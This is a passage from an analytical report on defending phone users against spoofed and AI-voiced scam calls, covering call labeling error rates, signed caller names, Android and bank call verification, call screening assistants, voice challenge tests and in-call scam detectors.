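Suppose a carrier scores 1,000,000 calls, of which 3.5 percent are bad. (This is the robocall share that TransNexus reported for July 2026, used here as a stand-in.) If the engine flags 95 percent of the 35,000 bad calls and 1 percent of the 965,000 good ones, it flags 33,250 bad calls and 9,650 good ones. Good calls make up 22.5 percent of the flagged calls, despite the 1 percent error rate, because there are almost 28 good calls for every bad one.

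The other rows show what could happen as fluent agents evade the engine and the carrier responds. All of the rates are illustrative.

| Bad calls caught | Good calls wrongly flagged | Bad calls missed | Innocent calls flagged | Innocent share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,750 | 9,650 | 22.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 14,000 | 9,650 | 31.5% |
| 80% | 2% | 7,000 | 19,300 | 40.8% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 14,000 | 965 | 4.4% |

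When the catch rate falls to 60 percent, eight times as many bad calls get through, while the number of innocent callers harmed stays the same. Flagging calls at a lower score, as in the third row, is tempting because it halves the number of missed calls, but it also doubles the number of innocent callers harmed. In the last row, the carrier accepts the lower catch rate and acts only on strong evidence, such as a number on a do-not-originate list or a provider with a long record of illegal traffic. That seems the better policy for blocking, where a mistake can make someone miss a call from a hospital. A label does less damage, so a carrier can reasonably apply one on weaker evidence.

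The share of bad calls matters as much as the engine's accuracy. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a Truecaller report that 6.8 of every 10 calls Brazilians receive from outside their contacts are spam. If 68 percent of calls were bad, only 0.5 percent of the calls the first engine flagged would be innocent. The real figure would be higher, because calls from honest strangers look more like spam than calls from friends do. But a warning is still much safer on a phone, which can exclude the owner's contacts, than in a network that scores everyone's calls.

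### Wrongly labeled callers and their redress

Labels and blocks attach to phone numbers, so the 9,650 mistakes would fall unevenly on honest callers. A few clinics and schools might have nearly all their calls flagged, while most callers had none. A label can also reinforce itself, because fewer people answer a clinic that appears as "Spam Likely", and the lower answer rate worsens its number's score.

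Callers have the clearest rights when a provider blocks their calls. A provider that blocks a call based on analytics must notify the caller immediately. Under the 2025 order, it does so with the signaling code 603+, which distinguishes analytics blocks from other failed calls. The FCC also requires providers to offer a point of contact for disputes and to give a status update within 24 hours. Subscribers can ask their provider for a list of the calls to them that it has blocked.

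A labeled caller gets no such signal, because the phone rings normally and the warning appears only on the recipient's screen. The clinic may find out when a patient mentions it. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* covers labels as well as blocks and recommends that providers and analytics companies publish a way to submit requests. It has a separate category for critical requests, including those about urgent medical notices, extreme weather warnings and banks' fraud alerts. These are industry recommendations, not FCC rules, and a caller may have to contact several analytics companies to clear one number.

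Nobody seems to have published a sound measurement of how often carriers label the wrong calls, or of how much harm the mistakes cause. The 2024 study describes the accuracy of labels as "difficult or impossible" to evaluate, because the engines have little context and their methods are private. Counting successful disputes would miss every caller who never learned of the label. An auditor could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of flagged calls, establishing who made each one and asking the recipients whether they had wanted it. Analytics companies already have the list of calls this would require.

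## Confirming who is calling at the recipient's phone

A level A signature gives the recipient's phone company evidence that the caller is authorized to use the displayed number, but the name on the screen usually comes from a separate lookup. The company searches a Caller ID Name (CNAM) database for the number and displays the subscriber's name listed there. According to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), a draft proposal on caller names, these databases are still the only widespread source of such names in the United States. YouMail told the FCC that their accuracy varies considerably and that some lawful callers manipulate the entries to get more people to answer. Because the search starts from the number, a fraudster who spoofs a bank's number can get the bank's name displayed as well.

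Better evidence of who is calling can come from a signed name, from the phone or institution that is supposedly calling, or from a secret that the caller and recipient already share.

### Sending a signed name with the call

With Rich Call Data, the standard for signed call branding, the signing provider adds the caller's name to the token it already signs. The token can also include the reason for the call, the web address of a logo, and a short code computed from the image so that a swapped image can be detected. A call that loses its signature also loses the name, so a signed name could have reached at most about 55 percent of the calls in TransNexus' August 2026 data.

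The signature protects the name from alteration, but someone still has to verify that it is true, and the FCC's proposal would give that job to the originating side. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), the duty would extend to companies that sell call branding. Whenever the recipient's provider shows that a call received an A, for example with a green check mark, it would also have to show a verified name. Providers might also send logos and the purpose of the call (Mintz, 2025). In the version published in the Federal Register (2025) on December 5, the FCC also asks whether to require Rich Call Data.

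The same proposal would have gateway providers mark calls from abroad and have the recipient's provider display the mark. The mark would be a useful warning on a call supposedly from the local bank branch, although some banks have call centers overseas.

Replies to the first round of comments were due on February 3, 2026, according to Mondaq. Readymode's *New FCC Compliance Changes To Keep An Eye On in 2026* (2026) later noted that the FCC had not yet addressed the comments. The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

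The main weakness is that a provider willing to give a fraudster's calls an A-level attestation can also vouch for a false name. In joint comments with two other advocacy groups, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) objects that a caller with an A may only be renting the number. A verified name would help if someone independent had checked it, but under the proposal the company that supplied the number could also check the name.

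TransNexus is less worried in *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name*, because the rule would not require providers to show a name on every A-level call. A provider that distrusts the signing company could remove both the check mark and the name, or display a spam warning. This would protect recipients from signers with a known bad record, but a new company has no record to judge. A provider that finds verified names expensive could also comply by dropping the check mark from every call, which would leave its customers with less information than they have now.

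Banco do Brasil, a bank with more than 80 million customers, has been using signed identification since September 2026. According to *BB passa a usar tecnologia de origem verificada em ligações* (Máximo, 2026), the system attaches a digital signature to calls from 4003-3001, the number the bank uses to call customers. The customer's phone company checks the signature, and the phone can then show that the call came from the bank. Customers don't have to pay or install anything, but the bank recommends a 4G or 5G connection, and the display varies by phone and carrier. The regulator, Anatel, developed the system and takes part in validating it, so the bank's carrier is not the only party confirming the caller's name.

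In tests of branded calling, the share of calls that customers answered rose by about 30 percent, which gives legitimate businesses a reason to adopt it. But a wrongly issued brand could do more harm than no brand, because people would probably answer a fraudster more readily too.

### Checking with a contact's phone

Google's fake call detection, announced in June 2026, targets callers who falsely display the number of someone in the recipient's contacts. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that when a contact calls, the contact's phone silently sends a confirmation to the recipient's phone as an encrypted message over Rich Communication Services (RCS), the successor to text messaging. If no confirmation arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's phone. If the reply shows that the contact's phone is not making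 a call, the recipient sees a warning to hang up.

Suppose a thief spoofs a mother's number and has a voice agent speak to her son in her cloned voice. The son's phone gets no confirmation, queries the mother's real phone, and displays a warning. The result would be the same even if the cloned voice were perfect, because the check doesn't analyze the voice.

Both people need Android 12 or later, Google's phone, contacts and messages apps, and working RCS. The feature is on by default, and Google began the rollout with its own Pixel phones. Android Authority points out that, unlike STIR/SHAKEN, it doesn't need carrier support. If the mother's phone lacks the feature, her genuine calls send no confirmation either, so the son can't use a missing confirmation to identify a fake call, and the feature doesn't protect him.

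Google doesn't explain what happens if the mother's phone is switched off, out of range or in use on another call. The warning depends on a reply from her phone, so if the phone is off or out of range, a fake call would presumably ring as usual. The son therefore can't take the absence of a warning as proof that his mother is calling. Even a successful check confirms only that the call comes from her phone, so a thief with her unlocked phone would pass.

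The feature is part of a wider set of caller ID protections that somewhat reduce privacy. Google's *Use caller ID & spam protection* explains that the phone sends Google the numbers of callers outside the contact list, but Google does not get numbers from the list.

### Checking with the bank

Banks can confirm calls through the apps that many customers already have. TechRepublic's *Google Launches New Android Security Features to Fight Scams, Theft* (2026) reported that Google introduced this feature, called verified financial calls, in May 2026. The first partners were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. By October, Google was also working with Banco do Brasil, according to Pogorelec's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026).

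When a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the bank is not calling. A bank can also list numbers that it uses only to receive calls, and Android ends any incoming call that displays one of them. The customer needs Android 11 or later and must have signed in to the bank's app. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, availability depends on the country, the carrier and the bank, and the feature doesn't cover every call. If the bank doesn't participate or the customer doesn't have the app, the call goes through as usual.

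Google's pages differ on what happens when the bank gives no clear answer. In Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank is not calling. On the help page, the phone ends the call if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. If the bank's systems were down, the first rule could let an impostor through, while the second would also hang up on the real bank. For banks, hanging up on a genuine call is probably the less harmful mistake, because the customer can call back. A hospital should be more hesitant to adopt the second rule.

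The list of numbers that only receive calls avoids this problem because the phone doesn't need a reply from anyone. Banco do Brasil never calls customers from 4004-0001, its main helpline in large cities, but fraudsters display that number to look genuine. The bank counted more than 77,000 such calls in the first week of blocking on Android phones (Máximo, 2026, *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas*).

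The bank made an average of 1.5 million calls a month to customers in 2025, or roughly 345,000 a week. The blocked calls were more than a fifth as numerous, even though they involved only one number and only Android phones. The figure counts calls rather than victims, and nobody knows how many of the calls would have succeeded. But it should include almost no legitimate calls, because none can come from that number.

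### Proving identity through the sound of the call

A caller can also prove through the call audio that they hold a secret. AuthLoop, which Bradley Reaves, Logan Blue and Patrick Traynor presented in 2016, used modem signals in the audio to carry out a cryptographic exchange modeled on the one that secures websites. It could therefore work over older networks that drop call signatures.

CallShield hides its messages in live speech. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, describe it as the first system to authenticate callers entirely through audio. That is hard to square with AuthLoop, so the newer part is the hiding place. The system works as follows:

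1. The caller and the recipient exchange a secret key before any call, for example when a customer registers with a bank.
2. During the call, software changes the speech very slightly. Each slice of 40 milliseconds carries one bit, which gives 25 bits per second.
3. Software at the other end recovers the bits, corrects errors and requests another copy of any message it cannot repair.
4. The two devices exchange four messages. One device sends a challenge, and the other uses the key to compute a reply that nobody without the key could produce.

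Each call has its own challenge, so a recording of an earlier call won't pass the check. A cloned voice doesn't help either, because the recipient's device checks the reply to the challenge, not the caller's voice. A bank's own voice agent could pass if the bank gave it the key.

The channel is so slow that a 128-bit reply would take about five seconds to send, even without error correction. The whole exchange takes 63 seconds on average, including up to three retransmissions. That is more than half the average length of a deceptive call in the 2024 vishing experiment, so a recipient who talks freely could easily give away a password before the check finished. CallShield would protect only recipients who stayed on the line for about a minute without revealing anything sensitive.

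Rabhi and colleagues tested the system with noise, delay, filtering and compression.

| Measure | Clean audio | Common distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Single bits recovered correctly, at the strongest setting | 98% | Above 90% |
| Genuine callers who passed, after error correction and retransmission | 99.2% | Above 95% |
| Callers without the key who passed | 0% | 0% |

Without error correction, only 67 percent of messages arrived intact on clean audio, so most of the reliability comes from repairing and resending messages. The hidden signal only slightly degraded the speech, which scored above 4.2 on a standard quality scale with a maximum of about 4.5.

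The zero in the last row is expected if the cryptography is sound, and it holds only for the attackers the researchers considered. These attackers can spoof numbers, synthesize voices, replay old calls and modify their own phones, but they cannot steal the key, take over a call in progress or control a phone company.

Genuine calls that fail the check could cause more trouble in practice. With CallShield on Banco do Brasil's 1.5 million monthly calls, up to 12,000 would fail if the lines were clean and up to 75,000 if they were distorted. The bank would have to tell customers to call back after a failed check rather than assume the caller is a thief.

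Each pair of callers also needs its own key and compatible software at both ends. A bank that can deliver keys through its app could confirm calls in the app instead, which should take much less than a minute. CallShield seems more useful for relatives with different makes of phone, or in places with phone service but no internet.

### Code words and calling back

A family can do something similar without software by agreeing on a code word in person. When a caller who sounds like a daughter asks for bail money, the parent asks for the word. The parent doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real, which voice cloning makes hard to do reliably.

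A code word is weaker than a cryptographic key because the caller has to say it aloud, and anyone who hears it can reuse it. It also works only if a frightened parent remembers to ask for it. A fluent agent would have an excuse ready for not giving it, such as an injury or a bad line. Ordinary excuses worked well on the volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' experiment, so the family should decide in advance that no excuse counts. If the daughter really has forgotten the word, the parent can hang up and call her.

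Calling back works because spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen but not where an outgoing call goes. A customer who hangs up on a fake bank call and dials the bank's number will normally reach the bank, even if the fraudster displayed that number. Google recommends taking the number from the bank's website or the payment card, since a number the caller reads out may connect to the fraudster.

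Hanging up and calling back takes the customer some time on hold, and it could burden the bank much more. Banco do Brasil received an average of 2.3 million calls a month in 2025. If every customer it called had hung up and called back, it would have received another 1.5 million calls a month, an increase of 65 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because many people don't answer. Calling back makes more sense as a rule for requests involving money, passwords or account access than for every call.

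A bank that calls its customer to confirm a payment relies on the same principle, but a scammer can undermine this check by persuading the customer to turn on call forwarding. Pogorelec reports that Android will stop apps from enabling forwarding in the background and warn users who type in a forwarding code, starting in early December 2026 on Pixel and some other phones.

### How the checks fare against a fluent impostor

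An impostor can display the number of the person or institution it imitates, or call from an unrelated number and claim that identity aloud. The table applies when the relevant features are installed and the companies vouching for callers are honest.

| Check | Voice agent displays the bank's or relative's number | Voice agent calls from an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Signed name | No verified name appears | The renter's name appears, if any |
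| Fake call detection | Warning, if the number belongs to a contact | No check |
| Verified financial calls | Android ends the call | No check |
| CallShield | Caller cannot prove identity | Caller cannot prove identity |
| Code word | Caller cannot give it | Caller cannot give it |
| Calling back | Customer or relative reaches the real person or bank | Same |

A more fluent voice agent would not change any of these results. Each check tests whether the caller has something, such as a key, a phone or a bank's systems, and a language model can't obtain these by talking.

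Google's two features run automatically, but only when the caller uses a number that the phone links to a known identity, so an impostor can avoid them by calling from a rented number. Code words and calling back can be used whatever number the call comes from, but the recipient has to decide to use them, and a persuasive agent can try to talk the recipient out of it. A fraudster can also explain a warning away while the victim is still listening ("our system is being upgraded today"). Ending fake bank calls, as Android does, is therefore safer than showing a warning, provided that the bank's answer is reliable.

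The gap for calls from unrelated numbers would shrink if customers learned to distrust any "bank" call that arrived without a verified name. Banco do Brasil could eventually teach its customers this, because it makes its calls from a single signed number. In the United States, the same advice would make people hang up on many real banks whose calls arrive unsigned.

Verifying a caller's identity helps much less when the caller is a stranger. A roofer calling about an estimate shares no cryptographic key with the homeowner, and no saved contact or bank app can confirm the call. At most, the homeowner can see a verified company name, which shows that the company exists but not that it does honest work. Scammers who befriend their victims online are a harder case, because once a victim has saved the scammer's number, fake call detection will correctly confirm that each call comes from the scammer's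 phone.

Advice about which requests to refuse still works in these cases because it doesn't depend on who is calling. Banco do Brasil tells customers that it never asks them during a call to share passwords, authentication codes or personal data, install apps, or allow remote access to their phone. A customer who remembers that list can refuse a request without working out whether the caller is a thief, a machine or a real employee.

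## Screening unknown callers with an assistant

When a stranger such as a roofer or courier calls, an assistant on the phone can answer first, ask who is calling and why, and show the owner the reply. Apple, Google and Samsung all build this feature, known as call screening, into their phones, but their assistants differ in how much they decide on their own.

### How the three versions work

Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists three settings for calls from unsaved numbers on iOS 26. "Never" lets the phone ring, and "Silence" sends the call to voicemail. With "Ask Reason for Calling", Siri answers, and the phone rings only after the caller gives a name and a reason. The guide for iOS 27 mentions only one new calling feature, unrelated to screening, so these settings probably still work the same way.

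Google's Call Assist automates more of the decision. According to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, it hangs up if it classifies the call as spam, and otherwise rings the phone and shows the caller's reply. During screening, the owner gets a silent notification and can follow a live transcript. Automatic screening works only in the United States. Pixel owners in nine other countries must tap a button to screen each call, and Google's *June Pixel Drop* added India to that group in 2026.

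Samsung offers call screening on Galaxy phones with Android 16 and version 8.5 or later of its One UI software. An AI voice asks the caller questions while the owner reads a transcript. The owner can also hold a whole conversation without speaking by typing messages for the AI voice to read aloud (Samsung, *How to set up and use the Call screening feature*, 2026).

| | iPhone | Google Pixel | Samsung Galaxy |
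|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Owner picks a setting; Apple does not state the default | Owner turns on automatic screening, or taps a button during a call | Owner turns on screening, then a second switch for automatic screening |
| Calls it can screen automatically | Unsaved numbers | Suspected spam, possibly faked numbers, first-time callers | Suspected spam, phishing, unknown callers |
| Who judges the caller's answer | Owner | Assistant first, then owner | Owner |
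| Further exchange before the owner speaks | None described | Preset or AI-suggested replies, in manual screening | Typed replies, read aloud |

### A test that recordings failed

Screening began as a way to detect automated callers. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* introduced RobocallGuard in 2020, an Android app that answered calls from unknown numbers and asked whom the caller wanted to reach. A caller who said the owner's name within 35 seconds got through. If the caller had not said the name after 20 seconds, the assistant talked over them for five seconds. It labeled them a person if they were silent for at least half of that interruption, and a recording otherwise.

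The researchers reported that RobocallGuard could detect all of 8,000 real robocalls. Among 8,081 calls that a commercial honeypot recorded in spring 2018, they identified 79 groups with very similar scripts. They played the assistant one recording from each group, and it stopped all 79. A recording made for thousands of people does not contain the name of the person who answers. In a smaller trial, a commercial blocking app let through all ten robocalls from a number with no bad history, while RobocallGuard stopped them all.

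The app also correctly labeled 97.8 percent of robocalls as machines. (No whole number out of 79 gives that percentage, so the researchers must have counted something other than the 79 test calls.) The researchers reached that rate only after adding a rule for short recordings, which the app had mistaken for polite humans because they ended before the assistant interrupted.

### Why a good answer no longer identifies a person

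RobocallGuard's interruption test now gives the wrong result for AI voice agents, because they stop talking when interrupted. The researchers anticipated that the app might label an AI caller as human, but wrote that the caller would still need the owner's name, which could come from leaked data.

RobocallGuard required callers to give the name of the person they were calling. Phone makers' current assistants set an easier test, asking for the caller's own name and reason for calling, which any fluent caller can invent. Companies that sell voice agents document that their agents respond to the iPhone's prompt. Bringing back RobocallGuard's test would still stop campaigns that dial at random, but it would do little against a campaign that uses a stolen customer list.

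People also can't reliably recognize an AI-generated caller by ear. *SENTRY* (2026) cites a large study in which people correctly identified AI-generated callers only about 70 percent of the time, and frequent users of AI tools did no better than people who had never used them. Software that analyzes the voice during a call is a separate defense.

### What screening still does

The assistant asks who is calling and why before the owner speaks. The owner reads the answer as text and does not hear the friendly or urgent voice that makes a phone call persuasive. An assistant can also put the caller off without refusing outright, as many participants did in the 2024 vishing experiment. One of Google's preset replies tells the caller that the owner will call later, and the owner can then call the bank at the number printed on the bank card.

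Apple, Google and Samsung do not describe any check on whether the name a caller gives the assistant is true. Suppose a thief's agent tells the assistant, "This is Maria from your bank, about a $900 payment." The phone rings and shows the sentence, which might alarm the owner as much as hearing it would. Some owners may trust the call more because it got through screening.

Pixel phones save a transcript of every screened call, and the audio too if the owner chooses. Google does not store the transcript in the owner's account, which is good for privacy but means that investigators see the caller's words only if the owner shares them.

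Finally, screening costs the caller money. In the earlier example, 900 of the campaign's 1,000 calls were nearly free because nobody answered. A screening assistant answers those too. Google treats screened calls as regular incoming calls, so the caller's phone company presumably bills for them. The table below uses the prices from the 2024 experiment and assumes that every phone screens, that each screening takes 20 seconds, and that screening halves the number of owners who take the call.

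| | No phones screen | Every phone screens |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by a person or an assistant | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations with owners | 100 | 50 |
| Total cost | $39.65 | $91.04 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.40 | $1.82 |
| Cost per conversation if AI services cost a quarter as much | $0.13 | $0.58 |

The cost per conversation rises more than fourfold. That could make calling unprofitable for a telemarketer who earns a few cents per call, but it would hardly deter a fraudster, whose victims typically lose far more. A campaign could save money by hanging up on assistants, but then the owner is spared the call.

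### Asking the caller to perform a task

Some researchers have looked for a new test that machines fail. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking callers to make a sound, for example by humming a tune or singing, whereas website CAPTCHAs ask visitors to interpret something, such as distorted letters. The test targets human impostors who use software to convert their voice into another in real time. Such software learns mainly from ordinary speech, so humming or singing should make it produce audible faults.

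The system, D-CAPTCHA, works in three steps:

1. When a call seems suspicious, the system records a sample of the caller's voice and then sets a random task.
2. The caller has to respond within a short time limit, about one second.
3. Software checks that the response sounds real and contains the task. It also compares the voice with the earlier sample, so that the impostor can't switch off the converter to perform the task.

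Accuracy ranged from 91 to 100 percent depending on the task, compared with 71 percent when detectors had no task. An accuracy of 91 percent is too low for screening every unknown caller. If 10 of 1,000 unknown callers used a cloned voice, and the test were right 91 percent of the time for both groups, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 89 honest callers. The test makes more sense for calls that already look suspicious, which is the use Yasur and colleagues designed it for.

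The tasks aged quickly. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, found that a newer voice converter made six of the nine D-CAPTCHA tasks ineffective. They then tested 20 tasks on 100 people, using 18,600 genuine recordings and 1.6 million fakes. Each recording got a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means worse performance:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − task done) + share of words lost + (1 − quality ÷ 5)]

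"Task done" is 1 if the caller performs the task and 0 if not, and software rates sound quality on a five-point scale. A caller who performs the task, loses 10 percent of the words and gets a quality rating of 4 scores 0.10. A fake caller that fails the task, loses 40 percent of the words and gets a quality rating of 3.5 scores 0.57.

The middle column of the next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores worse than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often human raters judged that real people had performed the task properly.

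| Task | Fake scores worse | Real people who did it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 56% | n/a |
| Speaking over instrumental music | 98% | 96% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 97% | 87% |
| Reading foreign words | 97% | 99% |
| Whispering | 92% | 95% |
| Holding the nose | 63% | 43% |
| Clapping while speaking | 51% | 85% |

The ten best tasks averaged 88.7 percent. Speaking over music scored highest, but it requires a second device to play the music, so the researchers left it out of their smartphone tests.

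Mittal and colleagues also asked people to judge a harder set of recordings. The participants were right 72.6 percent of the time on their own and 79.4 percent when they could see the machine's prediction. Accuracy rose to 84.5 percent when the machine decided the cases that people were unsure about, and the machine alone reached 87.7 percent. The researchers want a person to stay in charge of the decision, which is reasonable for a bank's call center, but in these results that was about three points less accurate than using the machine alone.

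In *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 system and got about a third of fake responses past its checks. They then retrained the checks, which cut the attack's success rates to 0.6 and 2.3 percent. The retrained checks were tested only against the researchers' own attack, so the low rates may not hold against a different one.

None of these tasks is likely to be reliable against the speech models of 2026. All three studies assumed a human impostor who understands the request and uses software only to change the voice. Mittal and colleagues considered text-to-speech systems but left them out because they handled emotion and rhythm poorly at the time. Nguyen-Le and colleagues expected language models to understand such requests before long. Nobody seems to have published a test of a current voice agent that hears the request and performs the task itself.

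Asking callers to read foreign words has probably lost most of its value as a test, since many current models speak several languages. Tasks that depend on the physics of a real mouth and room, such as speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth, may stay useful longer. Mittal and colleagues named difficulty with these physical effects as one of the two main weaknesses of voice converters. The other was a lack of variety in their training data, which developers can fix.

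*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested gestures against real-time face swaps in 108 live video-call sessions and found that some gestures helped detection little or not at all. Choosing the gesture at random defeats a video recorded in advance, but it cannot stop software that generates a response live. Response times separated real users from fakes only moderately, at 73 percent on the scale used in the table above. Timing could be an even weaker clue on the phone. The freight agents described earlier took two to three seconds to answer, but a person would also hesitate if a stranger asked them to hum a tune.

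### Are you human, or whom do you represent?

Even a perfect test of whether a caller is a machine would be a poor way to sort callers. In the table below, the clinic has a verified name that the phone can check, and the fraudster does not.

| Caller | "Are you human?" (perfect test) | "Whom do you represent, and can you prove it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic receptionist | Passes | Passes |
| Clinic's voice agent | Fails | Passes |
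| Fraudster in a call center | Passes | Fails |
| Fraudster's voice agent | Fails | Fails |

Without a reliable test, asking whether the caller is software works even less well, because only honest agents will admit it.

The distinction between human and synthetic voices is also becoming less clear. A Galaxy owner who types replies speaks through a synthetic voice. Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* describes Voice Translate, which translates a call in what sounds like each speaker's own voice. A detector could correctly identify the translated voice as synthetic but wrongly conclude that the caller is a machine.

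The second question is better if something checks the answer. The information needed for that check already exists. The network has verified the calling number if the call's signature survived, some calls carry a signed name, and Apple can identify business callers through its Apple Business Connect service or the carrier. An assistant could compare what the caller says with these records and warn the owner when, for example, a caller who claims to be from First Bank is using a number registered to a marketing firm. The assistant makers' guides do not describe this comparison.

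Many honest callers, such as a self-employed roofer, could not prove whom they represent, so an assistant should label such callers "unconfirmed" and leave the decision to the owner. Whether a caller is an AI is a poor basis for deciding which calls to let through, though it can still matter to the owner for other reasons, such as deciding how much to say.

### When an AI caller reaches an AI screener

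If the clinic's voice agent calls a phone with screening turned on, software handles both sides of the opening exchange. The clinic's language model writes a sentence, a synthesizer speaks it, and the phone turns the speech back into text for the patient to read. Each conversion can introduce errors and delay. A lawful caller would avoid both conversions by sending the reason for the call as text through Rich Call Data.

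Extra questions cost the phone's owner almost nothing, because Google's assistant runs on the phone without using Wi-Fi or mobile data. The caller pays for the line and the AI services, so another 20 seconds of questions would cost them about 7 cents at 2024 prices. Longer questioning would cost the clinic as much as the fraudster, so it makes sense only for callers whose identity the phone can't confirm.

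Two agents may also misjudge each other's pauses. A screener timed for human replies could repeat its question just as a slow agent starts to answer, causing the agent to stop and listen. There seem to be no published measurements of how often such calls fail.

A more capable screener could also expose its owner's private data. Google's suggested replies draw only on what the caller said during screening, so the assistant has little private information to reveal. Apple says the new Siri in iOS 27 can search the owner's email and photos and take action in apps, but does not describe it as answering strangers' calls. If a phone maker combined call screening with this kind of access, a persuasive caller would be talking to software that can read the owner's email. A screener should have access to as little of the owner's data and apps as possible, even if this makes it less helpful.

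### Wanted callers who don't get through

Much of the burden of screening falls on honest callers. Samsung tells owners that if they find a missed call they never noticed, the AI may have answered it and the caller may have hung up. *PSA*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reported that screened calls from genuine callers often produced no missed-call notification in iOS 26.0 and a test version of 26.1. This is one user's report, and Apple may have fixed the problem since. The San Antonio Observer's *Apple Is Bringing the "Phone" Back to iPhone* mentions mixed results with delivery and service calls in particular. Couriers seem especially likely to give up, because they have many more stops to make and often call only once, from the doorstep.

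To protect the patient's privacy, a nurse calling about a biopsy should not mention it to an assistant that transcribes the call, especially as Samsung's transcripts and summaries can appear on a locked screen. The nurse will probably say something vague, such as "I'm calling from the clinic about your appointment." A fraudster would say the same, so the nurse's discretion makes the honest call harder to recognize.

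Pollsters lose calls even when screening works, because many people who read "opinion survey" will not pick up. If people who screen their calls differ from those who don't, for example in age or trust in strangers, the poll's results will also be skewed.

The best data on honest callers comes from the RobocallGuard study. Its 21 student callers made 42 calls in which they knew the right name. All 42 got through, though the caller had to repeat the name in two of them. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7 percent. The participants were also fluent English speakers, and most were comfortable with technology.

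Other callers will find screening harder. Siri speaks the phone's default language, so a Spanish-speaking relative who calls an English-language iPhone from a new number may not understand the question. Samsung supports 13 languages, but the owner chooses one in advance without knowing who will call. Google warns that its assistant won't always understand or transcribe what callers say, and these errors matter more on a phone that hangs up on suspected spam.

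People who stammer may pause long enough for an assistant to treat them as finished. Many deaf people call through a relay service, in which an operator or software speaks the words they type and types back the replies. This delays each exchange, and the assistant may treat the silence as an empty line. The task-based tests would be worse for both groups. A one-second limit would exclude most relay callers, and a demand to sing or whisper could humiliate someone who already finds phone calls difficult. Fewer than half of the volunteers in the PITCH experiment held their noses properly while speaking, even with no time pressure and nothing at stake.

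Owners can prevent some of these failures by saving a clinic's number as a contact, since Google's assistant uses the contact list to decide which calls to screen. This doesn't help if the clinic calls from several lines. Google also advises people who forward their calls, perhaps to a relative who looks after them, not to use automatic screening, because screened calls aren't forwarded. For someone waiting for a biopsy result, the safest choice is to turn screening off until the call comes.

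## Detecting scams and synthetic voices during the call

Software on the phone can listen to a call and warn the owner if it seems suspicious. Some systems try to detect scams, and others try to detect synthetic voices. A synthetic voice does not prove that the call is a scam, because honest callers may also use AI voice agents, and a human caller may still be a scammer.

### Reading the conversation as it happens

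Most scam detectors work on text. Speech recognition turns both sides of the call into a running transcript, and after each turn a language model judges everything said so far. The words alone seem to provide most of the evidence. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested language models on 100 Turkish calls, both as raw audio and as transcripts. The transcripts worked better, and the best F1 score was 0.99. F1 falls with both missed scams and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Having a native speaker correct the transcripts made almost no difference. With only 100 calls, the score is probably too high.

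Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five language models, including GPT-4o, on transcripts of Chinese calls. Some transcripts came from real calls on public video sites. Others were invented, and the normal calls among them deliberately contained words that scammers also use. The models labeled each call as fraud or safe after every turn. Accuracy was 97 to 100 percent on the real calls, but most of the models raised many false alarms on the invented ones.

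Many of these alarms came from judging too early. In one call, an agent rebooking a customer's flight mentioned payment for the change fee, and the detector labeled the call fraud at the 15th of 28 utterances. When the researchers let the models answer "uncertain", the detector correctly classified the call as "safe" by the end. This option also delayed a justified warning. When a caller posed as a police officer, the original version raised the alarm at the sixth utterance, while the version that could answer "uncertain" raised it at the tenth, when he asked for ID card information.

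The table shows the trade-off for one model, Baidu's ERNIE, on the invented calls. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that scams made up half of the calls, as the accuracy figures imply.

| How the model judged | Scams caught | Normal calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After each turn, fraud or safe | 100% | about 43% |
| After each turn, with "uncertain" allowed | 94% | about 17% |
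| Once, after the whole call | 97% | 0% |

These normal calls were meant to sound suspicious, so most people's calls would trigger fewer false alarms. But scams are a small share of all calls, so false warnings would still add up, as they do for network labels.

A detector could also decide how long to wait based on what it has heard. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a system for customer-service conversations that waits through greetings and identity checks and makes a judgment once it hears telling evidence. That seems better than a fixed delay, because a scam's first revealing sentence can come at almost any point.

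Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, scored the sound of the call without using a transcript. Their system gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. The first score was higher for a randomly chosen scam than for a randomly chosen normal call 95 percent of the time, and after a minute this rose to more than 99 percent. A warning at that speed would often come in time, even on calls as short as those in the 2024 vishing experiment.

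The test was easy, though. Synthetic voices read scripted dialogues, and a combination of simple models given only the length of each call scored 86 percent. On a much larger set of Mandarin calls, the system was right 71 percent of the time, while labeling every call a scam would have been right 53 percent of the time. A bigger audio model that reasoned before answering had scored 84 percent on the same set.

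### What a warning does to the listener

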